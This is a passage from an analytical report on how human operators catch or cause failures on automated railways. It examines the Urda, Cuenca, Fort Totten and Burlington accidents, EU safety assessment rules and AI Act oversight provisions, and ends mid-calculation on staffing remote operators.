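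It would also be useful to know what the equipment would have done on its own. The German suburban train that ran its detection system in shadow mode could show this, because the driver and the system faced the same track and only the driver was in control. The driver added something when they braked and the system detected nothing, and the system would have added something when it detected an obstacle that the driver didn't react to, unless the obstacle was harmless, such as a plastic bag.

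One railway would still wait a very long time for enough cases. If 20 networks of similar size shared their records and each had two cases a year, they would have 300 in seven and a half years. Those cases would include fires, floods, software faults and things nobody has a name for, so a single success rate would hide a lot of variation. It might be more useful to know which cases the operators handled badly, and whether they failed to notice the problem, misjudged it or ran out of time.

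## What happened when automation failed and people decided

Investigators have examined a few cases closely enough to help show whether operators missed a problem, misjudged it or ran out of time. The deadliest was a collision at Urda, in the Spanish province of Toledo, on 28 October 2026, which killed 69 people and injured more than 200. A protection system had failed and several trains had stopped, so people had to decide how to get them moving again.

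### Urda, 08:31 to 08:53

Trains on the Madrid–Seville high-speed line run under LZB, a continuous form of automatic train protection. If LZB fails, trains can continue under the lineside signals. The controller then sends each driver a formal instruction, and both write it down. The controllers for this stretch work for the track manager, Adif, at Atocha in Madrid.

Two trains were heading for Seville on the same track. Iryo 6076 was in front with 152 people on board, and Renfe's AVE 2080 followed with 386.

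AITAT, the accident investigation authority, issued a first note the next day. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) gives the note's times and estimated impact speed. Most other details come from leaked recordings, described in Sur in English's *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (2026), or from the reconstruction of train movements in Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026).

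| Time | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails | Investigators |
| 08:31 | The AVE driver reports the fault to Atocha | Leaked audio |
| 08:36 | A controller tells him to restart the LZB equipment and resume at normal speed. He asks "At normal speed?" and the controller says yes | Leaked audio |
| 08:41 | The Iryo driver reports that she is standing at Urda's entry signal, and gets the same instruction | Leaked audio |
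| 08:43 | The AVE is first recorded moving | Press reconstruction |
| 08:48 | The Iryo driver calls again. Her equipment won't restart, so she is still standing there. The controller tells her to go when she can | Leaked audio |
| 08:51 | The AVE passes kilometre 111 at about 236 km/h | Press reconstruction |
| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo at kilometre 118.8, at 160 to 200 km/h | Investigators' estimate |

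The released recordings contain no order to stop the AVE and no warning to its driver about the train ahead. The reconstructed speeds are rough, and nobody had yet downloaded the data from the trains' recorders when AITAT wrote its note.

In the key sentence of its note, AITAT says that a chain of faults, instructions and actions may have led to the collision without the necessary barriers having worked. El Español's *Los investigadores creen que “la cadena de averías, instrucciones y acciones”* quotes the original Spanish. Óscar Puente, then transport minister, had blamed the control centre's decision, which he called "inexplicable". The note counts the equipment faults as part of the chain, but it leaves every hypothesis open and doesn't divide the blame, so Sur in English goes too far in presenting it as a severe blow to his account.

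### An order that suited only one of the trains

A rule existed for this situation. According to La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026), the AVE driver told Atocha that his display showed a target speed of zero when LZB failed. In the drivers' rule book, this means a train is somewhere between the driver and the next station's entry signal. The controller should then use a form called LZB3, which lets the driver continue on sight at no more than 40 km/h.

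The controller dictated form LZB4 instead. Under this form, the driver switches the equipment off and on again and resumes at normal speed, which can be up to 200 km/h under the backup protection. The Iryo driver received the same form, which was acceptable in her case because no train stood in front of her. An Adif directive in force since February 2025 also required the section ahead to be free of trains before a driver resumed under lineside signals.

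The AVE driver, who died in the collision, had grounds for suspicion and asked the right question. But nobody had told him about the Iryo train, and the person who answered him was responsible for knowing where the trains were.

Another driver reportedly refused a similar order. Iryo 6011 was about 50 km away, heading for Madrid, when Atocha told its driver to resume normally. According to Sur in English, investigators confirmed that he spotted the error and insisted on going more slowly. El Español, citing Puente, reports that the controllers then agreed with him, but La Voz de Galicia says he ignored the order. Libertad Digital's *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia del accidente* (2026), however, treats claims that other drivers refused orders as speculation that cast doubt on the dead driver.

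If the driver of 6011 did refuse, he was right to, even if the track ahead was clear and his refusal prevented nothing. To make that decision, he needed to know the rule but not the position of any other train.

### What the control centre knew

By 08:41, staff at Atocha had given the AVE permission to run at normal speed and had heard from the Iryo's driver that her train was stopped on the same track. According to the press reconstruction, the AVE didn't move until about 08:43, so cancelling that permission would have been enough to keep it from setting off.

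Ten minutes after the Iryo driver's first call, there was still time to stop the AVE. At 08:51 it was about 7.8 km from the Iryo. At 236 km/h, with the deceleration of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, it needed about 3.1 km to stop. The controllers therefore had roughly another minute to contact the AVE's driver. Unlike the Alvia's driver at Adamuz, they had both the information and the time to act.

It is not yet clear why nobody connected the two facts. The controller who took the Iryo driver's first call passed her to a colleague, so different people may have known different things. The staff were also unsure what to do. One told the AVE driver that they were "getting a bit confused", and another later asked whether this was just a normal zero target.

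Puente said that the screen at Atocha showed both trains in the same section, one moving and one standing. He also said that when the controllers cleared the entry signal for the Iryo, the preceding signal turned green instead of yellow. If he is right, clearing the signal removed the AVE driver's warning to expect a stop.

Libertad Digital has since reported on an internal Adif document that lists, besides the LZB failure, radio problems, brief losses of information from the track circuits and a loss of voltage near Urda station. Controllers depend on track circuits to see where trains are, so their display may have been less reliable than Puente suggested. The newspaper also reports that LZB had failed in March, July and September and that the document has disappeared from Adif's internal system. AITAT has not confirmed any of these reports.

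A month after the accident, the controllers complained of "brutal" saturation on the high-speed lines, according to RTVE's *Los controladores de Atocha denuncian saturación en la red del AVE*. They say that traffic has grown since Spain opened the railway to competing operators, but that Adif has not added staff to handle it. They also say the leaked recordings are fragments taken out of context, and they want fewer trains on the Madrid–Seville line when it reopens.

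Workload could explain why nobody revisited the AVE's order after the Iryo's driver called, though it doesn't explain the choice of form at 08:36. The failure affected six trains over about 63 km, and the AVE driver waited five minutes between reporting the fault and receiving his order. At that pace, one controller would need half an hour to deal with six trains one after another.

AITAT intends to examine organisational factors as well as the LZB faults. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) notes that controllers had long complained about working conditions and staff shortages. By early December AITAT had published nothing further, and six of the fifteen posts in its railway branch were vacant, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda*. A judge is also investigating the case under a secrecy order.

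The Urda accident is evidence about degraded operation, in which people have to pick the right rule while several things are going wrong. It can't be used to determine how well people handle unforeseen hazards. Both trains had drivers, and the system that failed was there to protect them. The hazard, a second train entering an occupied section, was familiar, and there was a form for it.

### Cuenca: a colleague catches the mistake

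Two years earlier, another Spanish controller had wrongly released a stopped train. La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026) quotes from the investigation by CIAF, AITAT's predecessor.

At 21:30 on 25 June 2024, an AVE bound for Madrid passed a stop signal as it left Cuenca station. The train protection system detected this and applied the emergency brake. The driver rang the control centre in Albacete, where the controller didn't realise that the train had passed a stop signal and authorised it to continue. Another controller discovered the error and had the train stop and go back.

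The controller had checked by eye that no other train was in the section. CIAF called this check the only effective barrier against a collision, and warned that it could fail because it depended entirely on people. The control centre had no alarm for some overruns of this kind and did not usually monitor trains continuously. CIAF found fifteen similar overruns between January 2023 and March 2025 and described a repeated systemic failure.

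At Cuenca, a colleague saw what the first controller had missed, which supports having a second person, although the earlier warning about dependence between checkers still applies. At Atocha, the controller consulted the colleagues present before giving the AVE its order, but the order was still wrong.

CIAF wanted technical safeguards. It made seven recommendations, five of them to Adif and its high-speed arm. When the national rail safety agency reported on those five in December 2025, it listed all of them as open, although Adif had rejected three:

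- Adif would not study switching off one version of the European protection system where two versions coexist. CIAF hoped this would reduce confusion between signals that look alike but require different responses.
- It would not use its automatic route-setting equipment as temporary protection when the newer version was out of service, because it regarded that equipment as a traffic management tool.
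- It said it did not understand a recommendation about compatibility between systems on adjoining stretches of line.

The recommendation closest to what happened at Urda was to review how controllers authorise a train to resume after an automatic emergency stop. Adif proposed changes to its rules in response, but had not completed them by the end of 2025. Finishing the review might not have prevented the collision, because the AVE at Urda had not passed a stop signal and was running under a different protection system. But Adif knew ten months before the collision that its procedures for restarting trains needed work.

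After an order to hold a train reached the wrong driver at Cortes de Navarra in May 2025, CIAF examined 98 conversations between drivers and controllers and found that both sides systematically broke the communication rules. They identified trains vaguely, failed to repeat messages and left out confirmations. Following the rules would prevent some misunderstandings, but it might not have helped at Urda, where the driver questioned the critical words and the controller confirmed them, so both understood the order.

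### Fort Totten: a train that the equipment lost

The closest test of this report's question was an accident in Washington on 22 June 2009. An automatic metro train with an operator in the cab hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the accident.

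The metro detects trains with track circuits, one for each section of line. A train's wheels normally short-circuit the signal in the rails, but near Fort Totten faulty equipment produced a false signal that resembled the real one. The receiver therefore kept reporting the section as empty even when a train was standing in it.

1. On 17 June, workers replaced a component of the track circuit. Over the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that entered it.
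2. The system sends speed commands only to trains it can detect, so each train lost its command and began to slow. It usually coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again and it carried on.
3. On 22 June, train 214 entered the section at only about 40 km/h and came to rest entirely inside it. The system no longer had any record of the train.
4. Behind it, train 112 had stopped automatically while the system could still detect train 214. At 16:57:20 it received a command to run at 89 km/h, and it accelerated.
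5. The operator pressed the emergency brake, but the train hit train 214 at about 79 km/h.

This operator had no instructions for a stationary train that the system couldn't detect. The hazard was therefore unforeseen for her, by the test used for the Cambrian lines. But some of the metro's engineers knew that a track circuit could fail in this way, because one had done so in 2005.

The NTSB tested how far ahead the operator could have seen. Because the track curved, part of the stationary train was visible from 360 m away, but all of it only from 143 m. If she had braked as soon as the whole train was visible, she would still have hit it at 39 km/h. If she had braked three seconds later, she would have hit it at 71 km/h. The NTSB concluded that she didn't have enough time to stop once the train was in full view.

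That conclusion leaves open the distance between 360 m and 143 m. The NTSB's figures imply that the train needed about 180 m to stop from 89 km/h, or 24.6 m/s. If it was already running at that speed when the other train came partly into view, the time she had to recognise the danger and brake was

$$\frac{360 - 180}{24.6} \approx 7 \text{ seconds}$$

She could in principle have prevented the accident, but she would have had to work out from a partial view around a bend that the train ahead was on her track, that it was not moving, and that her own train was not going to brake. Her experience suggested that it would brake, because the system had routinely stopped her behind other trains and started her again once they moved, and it had just done both. The NTSB found no sign that fatigue, alcohol or poor training played a part, and it cites research showing that people tend to trust a reliable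 system even over their own diagnosis.

The controllers had no better chance of preventing the collision. Their system produced about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, classed them as minor and cleared them from the screen automatically. The NTSB found that controllers could not have been expected to know a collision was coming. It also found no record of any operator reporting a lost speed command at that spot in the five days before the accident. As on the Cambrian lines, trains kept passing over a fault and controllers received no reports of it.

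Human judgement made the accident more likely, though only by chance. The operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against the metro's rules, because he didn't trust the automation to stop properly at stations. He had slowed for the train ahead, so his train stopped inside the faulty section instead of coasting through it. The NTSB notes that congestion could have slowed an automatic train there too. After the collision, he reported it, asked for the power to be cut and went back to help trapped passengers.

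### Two operators who stopped in time

Four years before Fort Totten, two operators on the same metro faced almost the same failure and prevented a collision. On 7 June 2005, a queue of trains built up in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations, and one stopped inside a track circuit that failed to detect it. The operator of the next train, which was running automatically, saw the stopped train ahead and realised that his train wasn't slowing. He pressed the stop button and halted about 15 m short.

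The operator of the second train told the control centre that he had a problem with his speed commands. When the first train moved off, his train pulled forward into the same faulty section and also disappeared from the system. The third train also received permission to proceed. Its operator saw that he was going too fast, applied the emergency brake and stopped about 6 m short of the second train.

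These are the best examples in this report of people making up for a hazard that designers had missed. The operators noticed a failure that the equipment had masked, and acted in time without knowing the cause. The examples also show that someone watching an automatic train can stay attentive enough to intervene. These operators were not necessarily more alert than the one at Fort Totten, because they may have had a better view or been going more slowly.

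The first operator's report did not protect the train behind him. About an hour and a half later, an engineer discussing a different fault overheard somebody mention the emergency braking and asked for the data. Engineers discovered only then that the track circuit had failed, and they immediately restricted traffic through the section.

The metro then failed to make lasting use of what it had learned. Its engineers wrote a better test for track circuits and a program to search the records for trains that the circuits had failed to detect. After Fort Totten, none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the test, and the metro could find no records of the monthly searches that the program's developers had recommended. The NTSB concluded that the test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten before the accident. Old data also showed that the circuit at Rosslyn had intermittently failed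 to detect trains since at least 1988. Even when an operator saves one train, others remain at risk until the railway finds the fault.

### Burlington and Kuala Lumpur

People sometimes rescue trains from dangers that other people created. On 14 March 2024, a commuter train passed a stop signal as it left Aldershot station in Burlington, Canada. It ran through a set of points and onto a track where another commuter train was approaching at 55 mph, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation R24T0064*. Both crews braked, and the trains stopped about 167 m apart. Together they carried more than 400 passengers, according to the Board's *Near-collision between commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario, highlights need for physical defences* (2026).

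The departing crew expected the other train to have passed already and the signal to let them go. The conductor was looking at a tablet and the driver was dealing with equipment in the cab, so neither saw that the signal was at stop. The crews did well to brake in time, but this only made up for a mistake that automatic protection could have prevented.

The Canadian investigators drew much the same conclusion. CityNews' *Human error almost led to ‘catastrophic’ 2024 crash involving 2 GO Trains* (2026) reports that they had looked into eight similar events since 2023 and thought these showed the limits of defences that rely on people always complying. They have called for equipment that stops a train automatically since 2000. Most recently, in Recommendation R22-04, they urged Transport Canada to introduce it faster on high-speed corridors and key routes. The department has cited interim measures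 and planned regulations, but the investigators rate its response as unsatisfactory and doubt that the risk will fall much before 2030. The United States has had such equipment on its high-hazard routes since 2020.

Driving a failed train manually can also endanger the automatic trains around it. On 24 May 2021, a driverless train carrying 213 passengers on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line collided in a tunnel with a manually driven empty train. More than 200 people were injured, and the Malaysian authorities blamed human error in moving the empty train.

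### Who knew what, and for how long

The table compares the people who could have prevented a collision or, at Cuenca, corrected a dangerous order. The entries for Urda are based mostly on leaked audio and press reports.

| Who could notice | Was the hazard foreseen? | Information | Time available | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urda, controllers | Yes, a rule existed | Two calls from the stationary train | About 12 minutes | Left the AVE's order in force |
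| Urda, AVE driver | Yes | A zero target on the display, but no word of the Iryo | Several minutes to question the order | Questioned it, then complied |
| Iryo 6011, driver | Yes | The order and the rule | Enough to argue | Insisted on a lower speed |
| Cuenca, second controller | Yes | A colleague's wrong authorisation | Unclear | Had the train stop and go back |
| Rosslyn, two operators | No | A view of the train ahead | Probably seconds | Stopped 15 m and 6 m short |
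| Fort Totten, operator | Not by the designers | A partial view, contradicted by the automation | About 7 seconds | Braked too late |
| Burlington, both crews | Yes | A view of the other train | Probably seconds | Stopped 167 m apart |

More time didn't reliably lead to better decisions. The controllers at Atocha had the most time and made the worst mistake, while the operators at Rosslyn had very little time and succeeded. One likely reason is that the Rosslyn operators could see the danger, whereas the Atocha controllers had to infer it from two phone conversations and a possibly faulty display.

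The table also doesn't show that people cope better with unforeseen hazards than with foreseen ones. At Rosslyn the cause was new, but the danger was a train straight ahead, about the most recognisable danger an operator can face. The AVE at Urda was heading for the same danger, but an ordinary-sounding order hid it. The important difference was the visibility of the danger, and unforeseen hazards can be visible or hidden.

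### Stopping is easier than restarting

In these cases, nearly all the good decisions were to stop or slow down. The bad decisions at Urda and Cuenca were to let a stopped train go, and the crew at Burlington made a similar mistake when they left the station.

An operator can stop a train on a suspicion. The operators at Rosslyn didn't have to know anything about track circuits, and if they had been wrong, their passengers would have lost a few minutes. But an operator who restarts a train at normal speed has to be right about everything that could be on the track ahead, including things the failed equipment would usually have checked. The evidence is often where the operator can't see it, and a mistake can kill people.

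In an invented example, a controller is justifiably 95% sure that a 10 km section is clear. A train crosses it in 3 minutes at 200 km/h, or in 15 minutes at 40 km/h, running on sight. If the controller faces this decision 100 times and always orders normal speed, about five trains will run towards an obstacle too fast to stop after seeing it. If the controller always orders on-sight running, all the trains can stop, but they lose a total of 20 hours. Ordering normal speed can therefore be a mistake even when the track is nearly always clear, as the controller believes.

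The controller also gets misleading feedback. In 95 of those 100 cases, the fast order would save 12 minutes and nothing bad would happen. A controller who gave it a dozen times without trouble could easily come to see it as the normal remedy for the fault.

On-sight running works because it allows for the controller being wrong. Another AVE, heading for Madrid on the opposite track, set off about a minute before the collision at Urda. According to Sur in English, it averaged between 34 and 73 km/h and stopped about 2 km from the wreck. Nobody has established what made it stop, but its driver had a far better chance of stopping short of wreckage at those speeds than at 200 km/h.

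Stopping a train also creates a hazard, because the next train can run into it. At Urda and at Fort Totten, the train that was hit had stopped, as a train should when it loses its signal from the protection system. Stopping therefore protects passengers only if the rest of the railway can detect the train and keep the following one away.

A person in the cab is well placed to stop a train for a danger visible from it, as at Rosslyn. A remote operator, as Funke and colleagues describe the job, would spend much of the time getting stopped trains moving again. Deciding to restart a train is harder than deciding to stop one, and it was the decision that went wrong at Urda and Cuenca. The Swiss drivers who couldn't establish where their locomotive was would have been badly placed to make that decision. Those who want to remove hazards by design can fairly say that equipment should check the conditions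 before any restart, but at Fort Totten the equipment itself restarted the train after a false report that the track was clear.

### How the rescues came to light

The proportion of successes in these cases doesn't show how often people decide correctly, because accident files overrepresent wrong decisions. If a controller at Atocha had cancelled the AVE's order at 08:42, the incident would probably have been recorded as a signalling fault that delayed some trains.

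Several of the rescues became known almost by accident. The public heard about the driver of Iryo 6011 because 69 people died 50 km away. Engineers learned what happened at Rosslyn because one of them overheard a conversation.

Recordings of routine calls would give a fairer sample. CIAF, which investigates accidents, has also reviewed 98 routine conversations, though it checked how people spoke and not whether the orders were right. Adif could review every case from the past few years in which LZB failed and a controller had to restart a train, checking which form the controller dictated and whether the section ahead was clear. There should be some cases, since LZB reportedly failed three times earlier in 2026 alone. The review would show whether the order at 08:36 was a rare lapse or the way controllers usually handled the fault.

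## What safety rules let operators count for, and how the role can be designed

A company that wants to automate trains in the European Union has to show that the change is acceptably safe. If its case relies on an operator, it has to include that person in the assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013, amended 2015), which engineers call the common safety method, sets out the procedure. It covers changes to operations as well as to equipment, so a company that takes drivers off its trains may have to follow it even if it does not change the trains themselves.

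### Three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

The company first judges whether the change is significant for safety. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it. Removing the driver from a main-line train would almost certainly be significant, and the company would then have to:

1. describe the system, including the people in it
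2. have a competent team list all reasonably foreseeable hazards in a hazard record
3. show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable
4. agree who is responsible for each safety measure, and demonstrate that the measures meet their requirements
5. have an independent body assess the work

The company can choose between three methods of showing that a risk is acceptable, or combine them.

| Method | What the company has to show | How an operator might come in |
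|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Widely recognised rules cover the hazard | A driver follows the rules for on-sight running |
| Reference system | A similar system already controls the hazard acceptably in similar conditions | A human driver is the benchmark for an obstacle detector |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk is acceptable, given the existing safeguards | A remote operator gets credit for stopping some trains in time |

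If a recognised code covers a hazard, the company doesn't have to analyse the risk any further. But *Code of practice*, from the EU's rail agency (ERA), defines a code as rules that can control a hazard "when correctly applied". At Urda, for example, a suitable form existed, but the controller dictated a different one.

The hazard record only has to contain reasonably foreseeable hazards. A company therefore can't claim credit for an operator who handles unforeseen hazards, because those hazards aren't in the record. If the company removes a driver, the assessment would count the loss of every listed task, such as watching for obstacles, but not the loss of the driver's ability to make sense of unlisted situations.

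### What happens when an operator gets credit

Explicit risk estimation gives an operator the most direct role as a safeguard. The analysis of self-driving trains by Foreste and colleagues shows how safeguards can be counted. They started with the failure rate they could allow for each automated function if nothing else prevented an accident. They then allowed a higher rate where technical, organisational or operational safeguards outside the automation reduced the risk. For example, they assumed that sensors or staff would test the train's horn every day.

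The same method works for an operator who catches failures. If $r$ is the highest acceptable accident rate and $q$ is the chance that the operator misses a failure, the equipment may fail at the rate

$$f = \frac{r}{q}$$

Suppose the limit is one accident in a million hours and the analyst expects the operator to miss one failure in ten. The equipment can then fail once every 100,000 hours and still meet the limit. If the operator actually misses half the failures, there will be an accident every 200,000 hours, five times the allowed rate. These figures are invented, but there is a real incentive to assume that the operator will catch most failures, because equipment built to a less demanding safety level is much cheaper and quicker to develop.

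Foreste and colleagues also assumed that the outside safeguards were fully independent of the automation. That assumption would be wrong for an operator who watches a screen that the automation supplies, as the controllers did on the Cambrian lines.

An assessor has reason to be strict about such credit because, under the regulation, minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. In the formula above, raising the operator's chance of a miss from 10% to 20% halves the failure rate allowed for the equipment. Human reliability analysts can easily differ by that much, so a company that relies heavily on an operator will find it hard to show that its result is robust.

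### The driver as benchmark

A safety assessment can also use the operator as the standard that a machine has to meet. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the common safety method lets a company use the human driver as the reference system for a train's computer vision. Because the regulation requires similar functions, the machine would have to match the driver only at particular ones, above all detecting objects and deciding whether they are obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji also report a consensus that colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye for a fairly simple comparison. If a system's inputs are dissimilar, the company would have to show at least the same safety in another way.

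This is why they want measurements of drivers, including their reactions to coloured cubes in a simulator. They hope the data will help turn DIN SPEC 91516, a preliminary German specification, into a full standard with performance targets.

Drivers vary widely in how far away they can detect a person, so it is unclear which driver the machine should match. In Russian field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, drivers detected an adult-sized figure at an average of 323 m, with individual results ranging from 147 to 600 m, and a child-sized figure at an average of 186 m. Even with an instant reaction and the deceleration of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, a train could stop within those average distances only if it were travelling no faster than about 77 km/h for the adult figure and 58 km/h for the child figure. A machine that matched the average driver would therefore still hit many people on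 a fast line. That may be acceptable under the regulation, since trains with drivers hit people too, but it is a modest target for a machine with better sensors.

A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only foreseen tasks. A detector could match drivers on every cube and still classify an abandoned pram as a harmless object, while some drivers would expect a parent to run after it. Dividing the driver's job into separate functions makes the job measurable but can leave out the connections between them.

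A machine could fail on unforeseen hazards and still be safer overall. Suppose that a driver prevents 30% of accidents from foreseen hazards and 20% from unforeseen ones, while a machine prevents 40% and none. If $u$ is the share of unforeseen hazards, the two are equally good when

$$0.3(1-u) + 0.2u = 0.4(1-u)$$

which gives $u = \frac{1}{3}$. With these invented figures, the machine is better unless more than a third of the hazards are unforeseen. The cube tests can help with the two figures for foreseen hazards, but nobody has measured the other three.

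Safety records would be a better basis for comparing a machine with a driver, because they include accidents from hazards that nobody had listed. But a new machine has no safety record. A regulator could partly make up for this by testing detectors on obstacles that it keeps secret from the developers. The developers would not have foreseen these obstacles, but the regulator would have, and each obstacle would be much less useful as a test once the developers learned of it.

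### Australia's duty to reduce risk

Matching the driver's performance would not be enough in itself under Australia's Rail Safety National Law. A railway company has to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and minimise those it can't eliminate. It has to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, what it knows or ought to know about the hazard and its remedies and, after these, the cost. The national regulator approved Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains under this law in 2018.

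This approach fits the view that designers should remove hazards before relying on people. If better sensors were available at a reasonable cost, a company could not reject them just because its drivers had always managed without them. But the duty extends only to what the company ought to know, so Australian law doesn't cover truly unforeseen hazards either. Companies are also less certain how much safety is enough than they would be under a fixed benchmark.

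### Human oversight under the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

This rule doesn't apply directly to trains. Annex I of the Act sorts products that already have their own EU safety laws into Sections A and B. Makers of high-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's requirements. Railways are in Section B, and Article 2(2) excludes most of the Act for that section, including Article 14. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reworded Article 2(2) in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*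 (2026), the parts that still apply to Section B products are the rule that classifies AI as high-risk, a new article on testing, and some final provisions, most of which amend other laws.

One of these final provisions could indirectly bring human oversight requirements into rail rules. The European Commission's *Article 106* adds a paragraph to the EU's rail interoperability directive. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 14 on human oversight, when it adopts certain rail rules about AI safety components.

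A train maker therefore has no duty under Article 14 itself, and will have a similar duty only if the Commission writes one into rail law. The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission a good deal of freedom. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 106 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, the Commission should consider each sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities.

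A test train might be checked against Article 14 of the AI Act before any rail rule requires it. The new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of Section B products in real conditions, under a plan that the company agrees with the responsible authority. These tests are meant to check the AI against the Act's requirements, including human oversight.

The separate route is controversial. industriAll Europe, a trade union federation, opposed moving more sector laws into Section B because this would exempt AI safety components from the AI Act's requirements. Its main concern was machinery, which legislators moved anyway, but the objection also applies to trains. The rail suppliers' association, UNIFE (2025), complained that digital laws such as the Act are often written for consumer markets and ignore how long rail products last. National authorities are still working out their role. Ireland's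 rail regulator, the CRR, says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it is preparing for possible wider duties on AI in rail. *Migration Strategy Research Report* (Solera Jimenez, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) lists the inconsistent alignment of national rules among the gaps that hold back automated trains.

Even applying Article 14 in full would not settle whether an operator can really help. In the Dutch trial with GoA2, the remote driver could correct the system but often had only about a second to do so. A lenient assessor might accept this as oversight because the driver could override the system, while a strict one would say that a second is too short for anyone to oversee it effectively. Rail rules could avoid this dispute by setting a minimum time for each decision they leave to an operator.

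### Blame without control

An operator who is formally in charge but can't do much may also be unfairly blamed for an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the nearest human can protect the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish argues that in cases including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, control had spread across people and machines while responsibility stayed with the operators.

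There are similar examples on railways. Courts convicted the Purley driver and later cleared him. After Urda, press reports cast doubt on the dead AVE driver, who hadn't known about the train ahead.

These cases show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often it is. An operator who had the information, time and authority to prevent an accident can still fairly bear some responsibility for it. At Atocha, the controllers together had all three, though perhaps no single controller did.

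A railway can deal with much of this before an accident by writing down, for each task it gives an operator, what the person will know, how long they will have and what they are allowed to do. If this shows that the person could not succeed, the railway should not list them as a safeguard. The common safety method similarly forbids a company to give another party safety requirements beyond that party's responsibility and control. Those parties are mostly companies and other organisations, but the principle makes as much sense for a driver.

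Blame also affects safety. Operators who expect punishment are less likely to report their own mistakes, and a railway that only blames the driver may leave a badly placed signal where it is.

### Conditions under which judgement helps

Designers can give operators decisions they have a fair chance of getting right, and the table lists five conditions for doing so. The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from accidents and small trials, because nobody appears to have compared railways that meet them with railways that don't.

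| Condition | Already in use | Proposed or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may stop a train, but restarting needs a technical check | Emergency stop controls, signals that protect occupied track | Technical protection that continues during fallback running |
| The train brakes first and asks afterwards | Automatic train protection | Braking for obstacles that AI detects, or when a remote link fails |
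| Operators see what the system doesn't know | Alarms for known faults | Asking a remote driver about uncertain signal readings |
| Staffing allows for shared failures | Not tested in the Dutch or Swiss trials | One remote driver for each train that needs driving |
| Reports of odd events lead to design changes | Hazard records that companies maintain in service | Routine records of unexplained braking and other interventions |

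### Stop freely, restart with a check

Drivers, passengers and platform staff should all be able to stop a train on suspicion, since a needless stop usually delays it by only minutes. Before the train restarts at normal speed, equipment that doesn't depend on the failed system should confirm that the track ahead is empty. Axle counters could do this by comparing how many axles entered a section with how many left. If the numbers differ, or the counter isn't working, the train may run only on sight. The controller could still hold the train, but could not overrule the check to permit a higher speed.

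Signals normally keep a train out of an occupied section, but a controller's spoken order can bypass them, as happened at Cuenca. A control-centre terminal could guard against this by withholding the number that a driver needs for a normal-speed order unless the section reads as empty.

In the earlier example, five of the 100 restarts involve a section that is not clear. If the check misses one blocked section in 100 and wrongly reports five of the 95 clear ones as blocked, one restart in 2,000 would send a train towards danger at full speed, instead of one in 20. About ten of the 100 trains would have to run on sight, losing two hours in total, compared with 20 hours if they all did.

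The railway has to pay for a second means of detection, and axle counters don't detect fallen trees. The calculation also fails if both systems share a fault. At Fort Totten, a check that used the same track circuit would have reported the section as empty too. Railways may be reluctant to use equipment for a purpose it wasn't built for, as Adif was with its route-setting equipment. That reluctance is reasonable, since controllers might trust such a check more than they should.

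### Brake first, ask afterwards

When the automation can't interpret something ahead, it can start braking and request help from a remote operator at the same time. A slow response then causes a delay instead of a collision. Slowing the train also gives the operator more time to decide.

The alternative is for the train to keep its speed while the operator decides. At 125 km/h, a train needs about 860 m to stop. If the operator gets ten seconds to answer, it covers another 350 m, so the automation would have to send its request at least 1.2 km before the possible danger. The Dutch system usually read signals too late for even immediate braking to stop the train in time, so a train run this way needs better sensors or a much lower speed.

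Needless braking is the main drawback. With the false alarm rate assumed earlier, one per 1,000 km, a fleet of 100 trains that each run 500 km a day would brake unnecessarily 50 times a day. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. If it has enough distance, the train could brake gently at first, then harder if the operator doesn't answer. Designers would still have to write exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous.

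If the train has already stopped when the operator answers, telling it to carry on means restarting it, so the technical check should apply.

### Show what the equipment doesn't know

A control-centre screen often shows a section of track as either occupied or empty. It could also show when and how the equipment last confirmed this. An operator who can tell "confirmed empty" from "no recent information" knows when to check with a driver or order a lower speed.

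At Fort Totten, when the system stopped detecting a train, it treated the train as gone. Because trains don't vanish, a better design would keep the train on the screen at its last known position, marked as lost, and hold the train behind until another section detected the missing one. After Rosslyn, the metro's engineers wrote a program to search old records for lost trains, which suggests that this design was feasible.

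More warnings can make a display harder to use, and operators may stop paying attention to them, as with the metro's track circuit alarms. It would help to show a doubt only when it affects a decision the operator is about to make, for example when a controller opens the form for restarting a train.

The display can only show doubts that the designers have programmed the system to detect. On the Cambrian lines, it would still have shown the missing speed restrictions as confirmed.

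### Staff for the shared failure

A railway can decide how many remote operators it needs by asking how long passengers may wait when one fault stops many trains. Suppose that $n$ trains stop, each needs an operator for a time $t$, and no train may wait longer than $W$ before its turn. The number of operators is then

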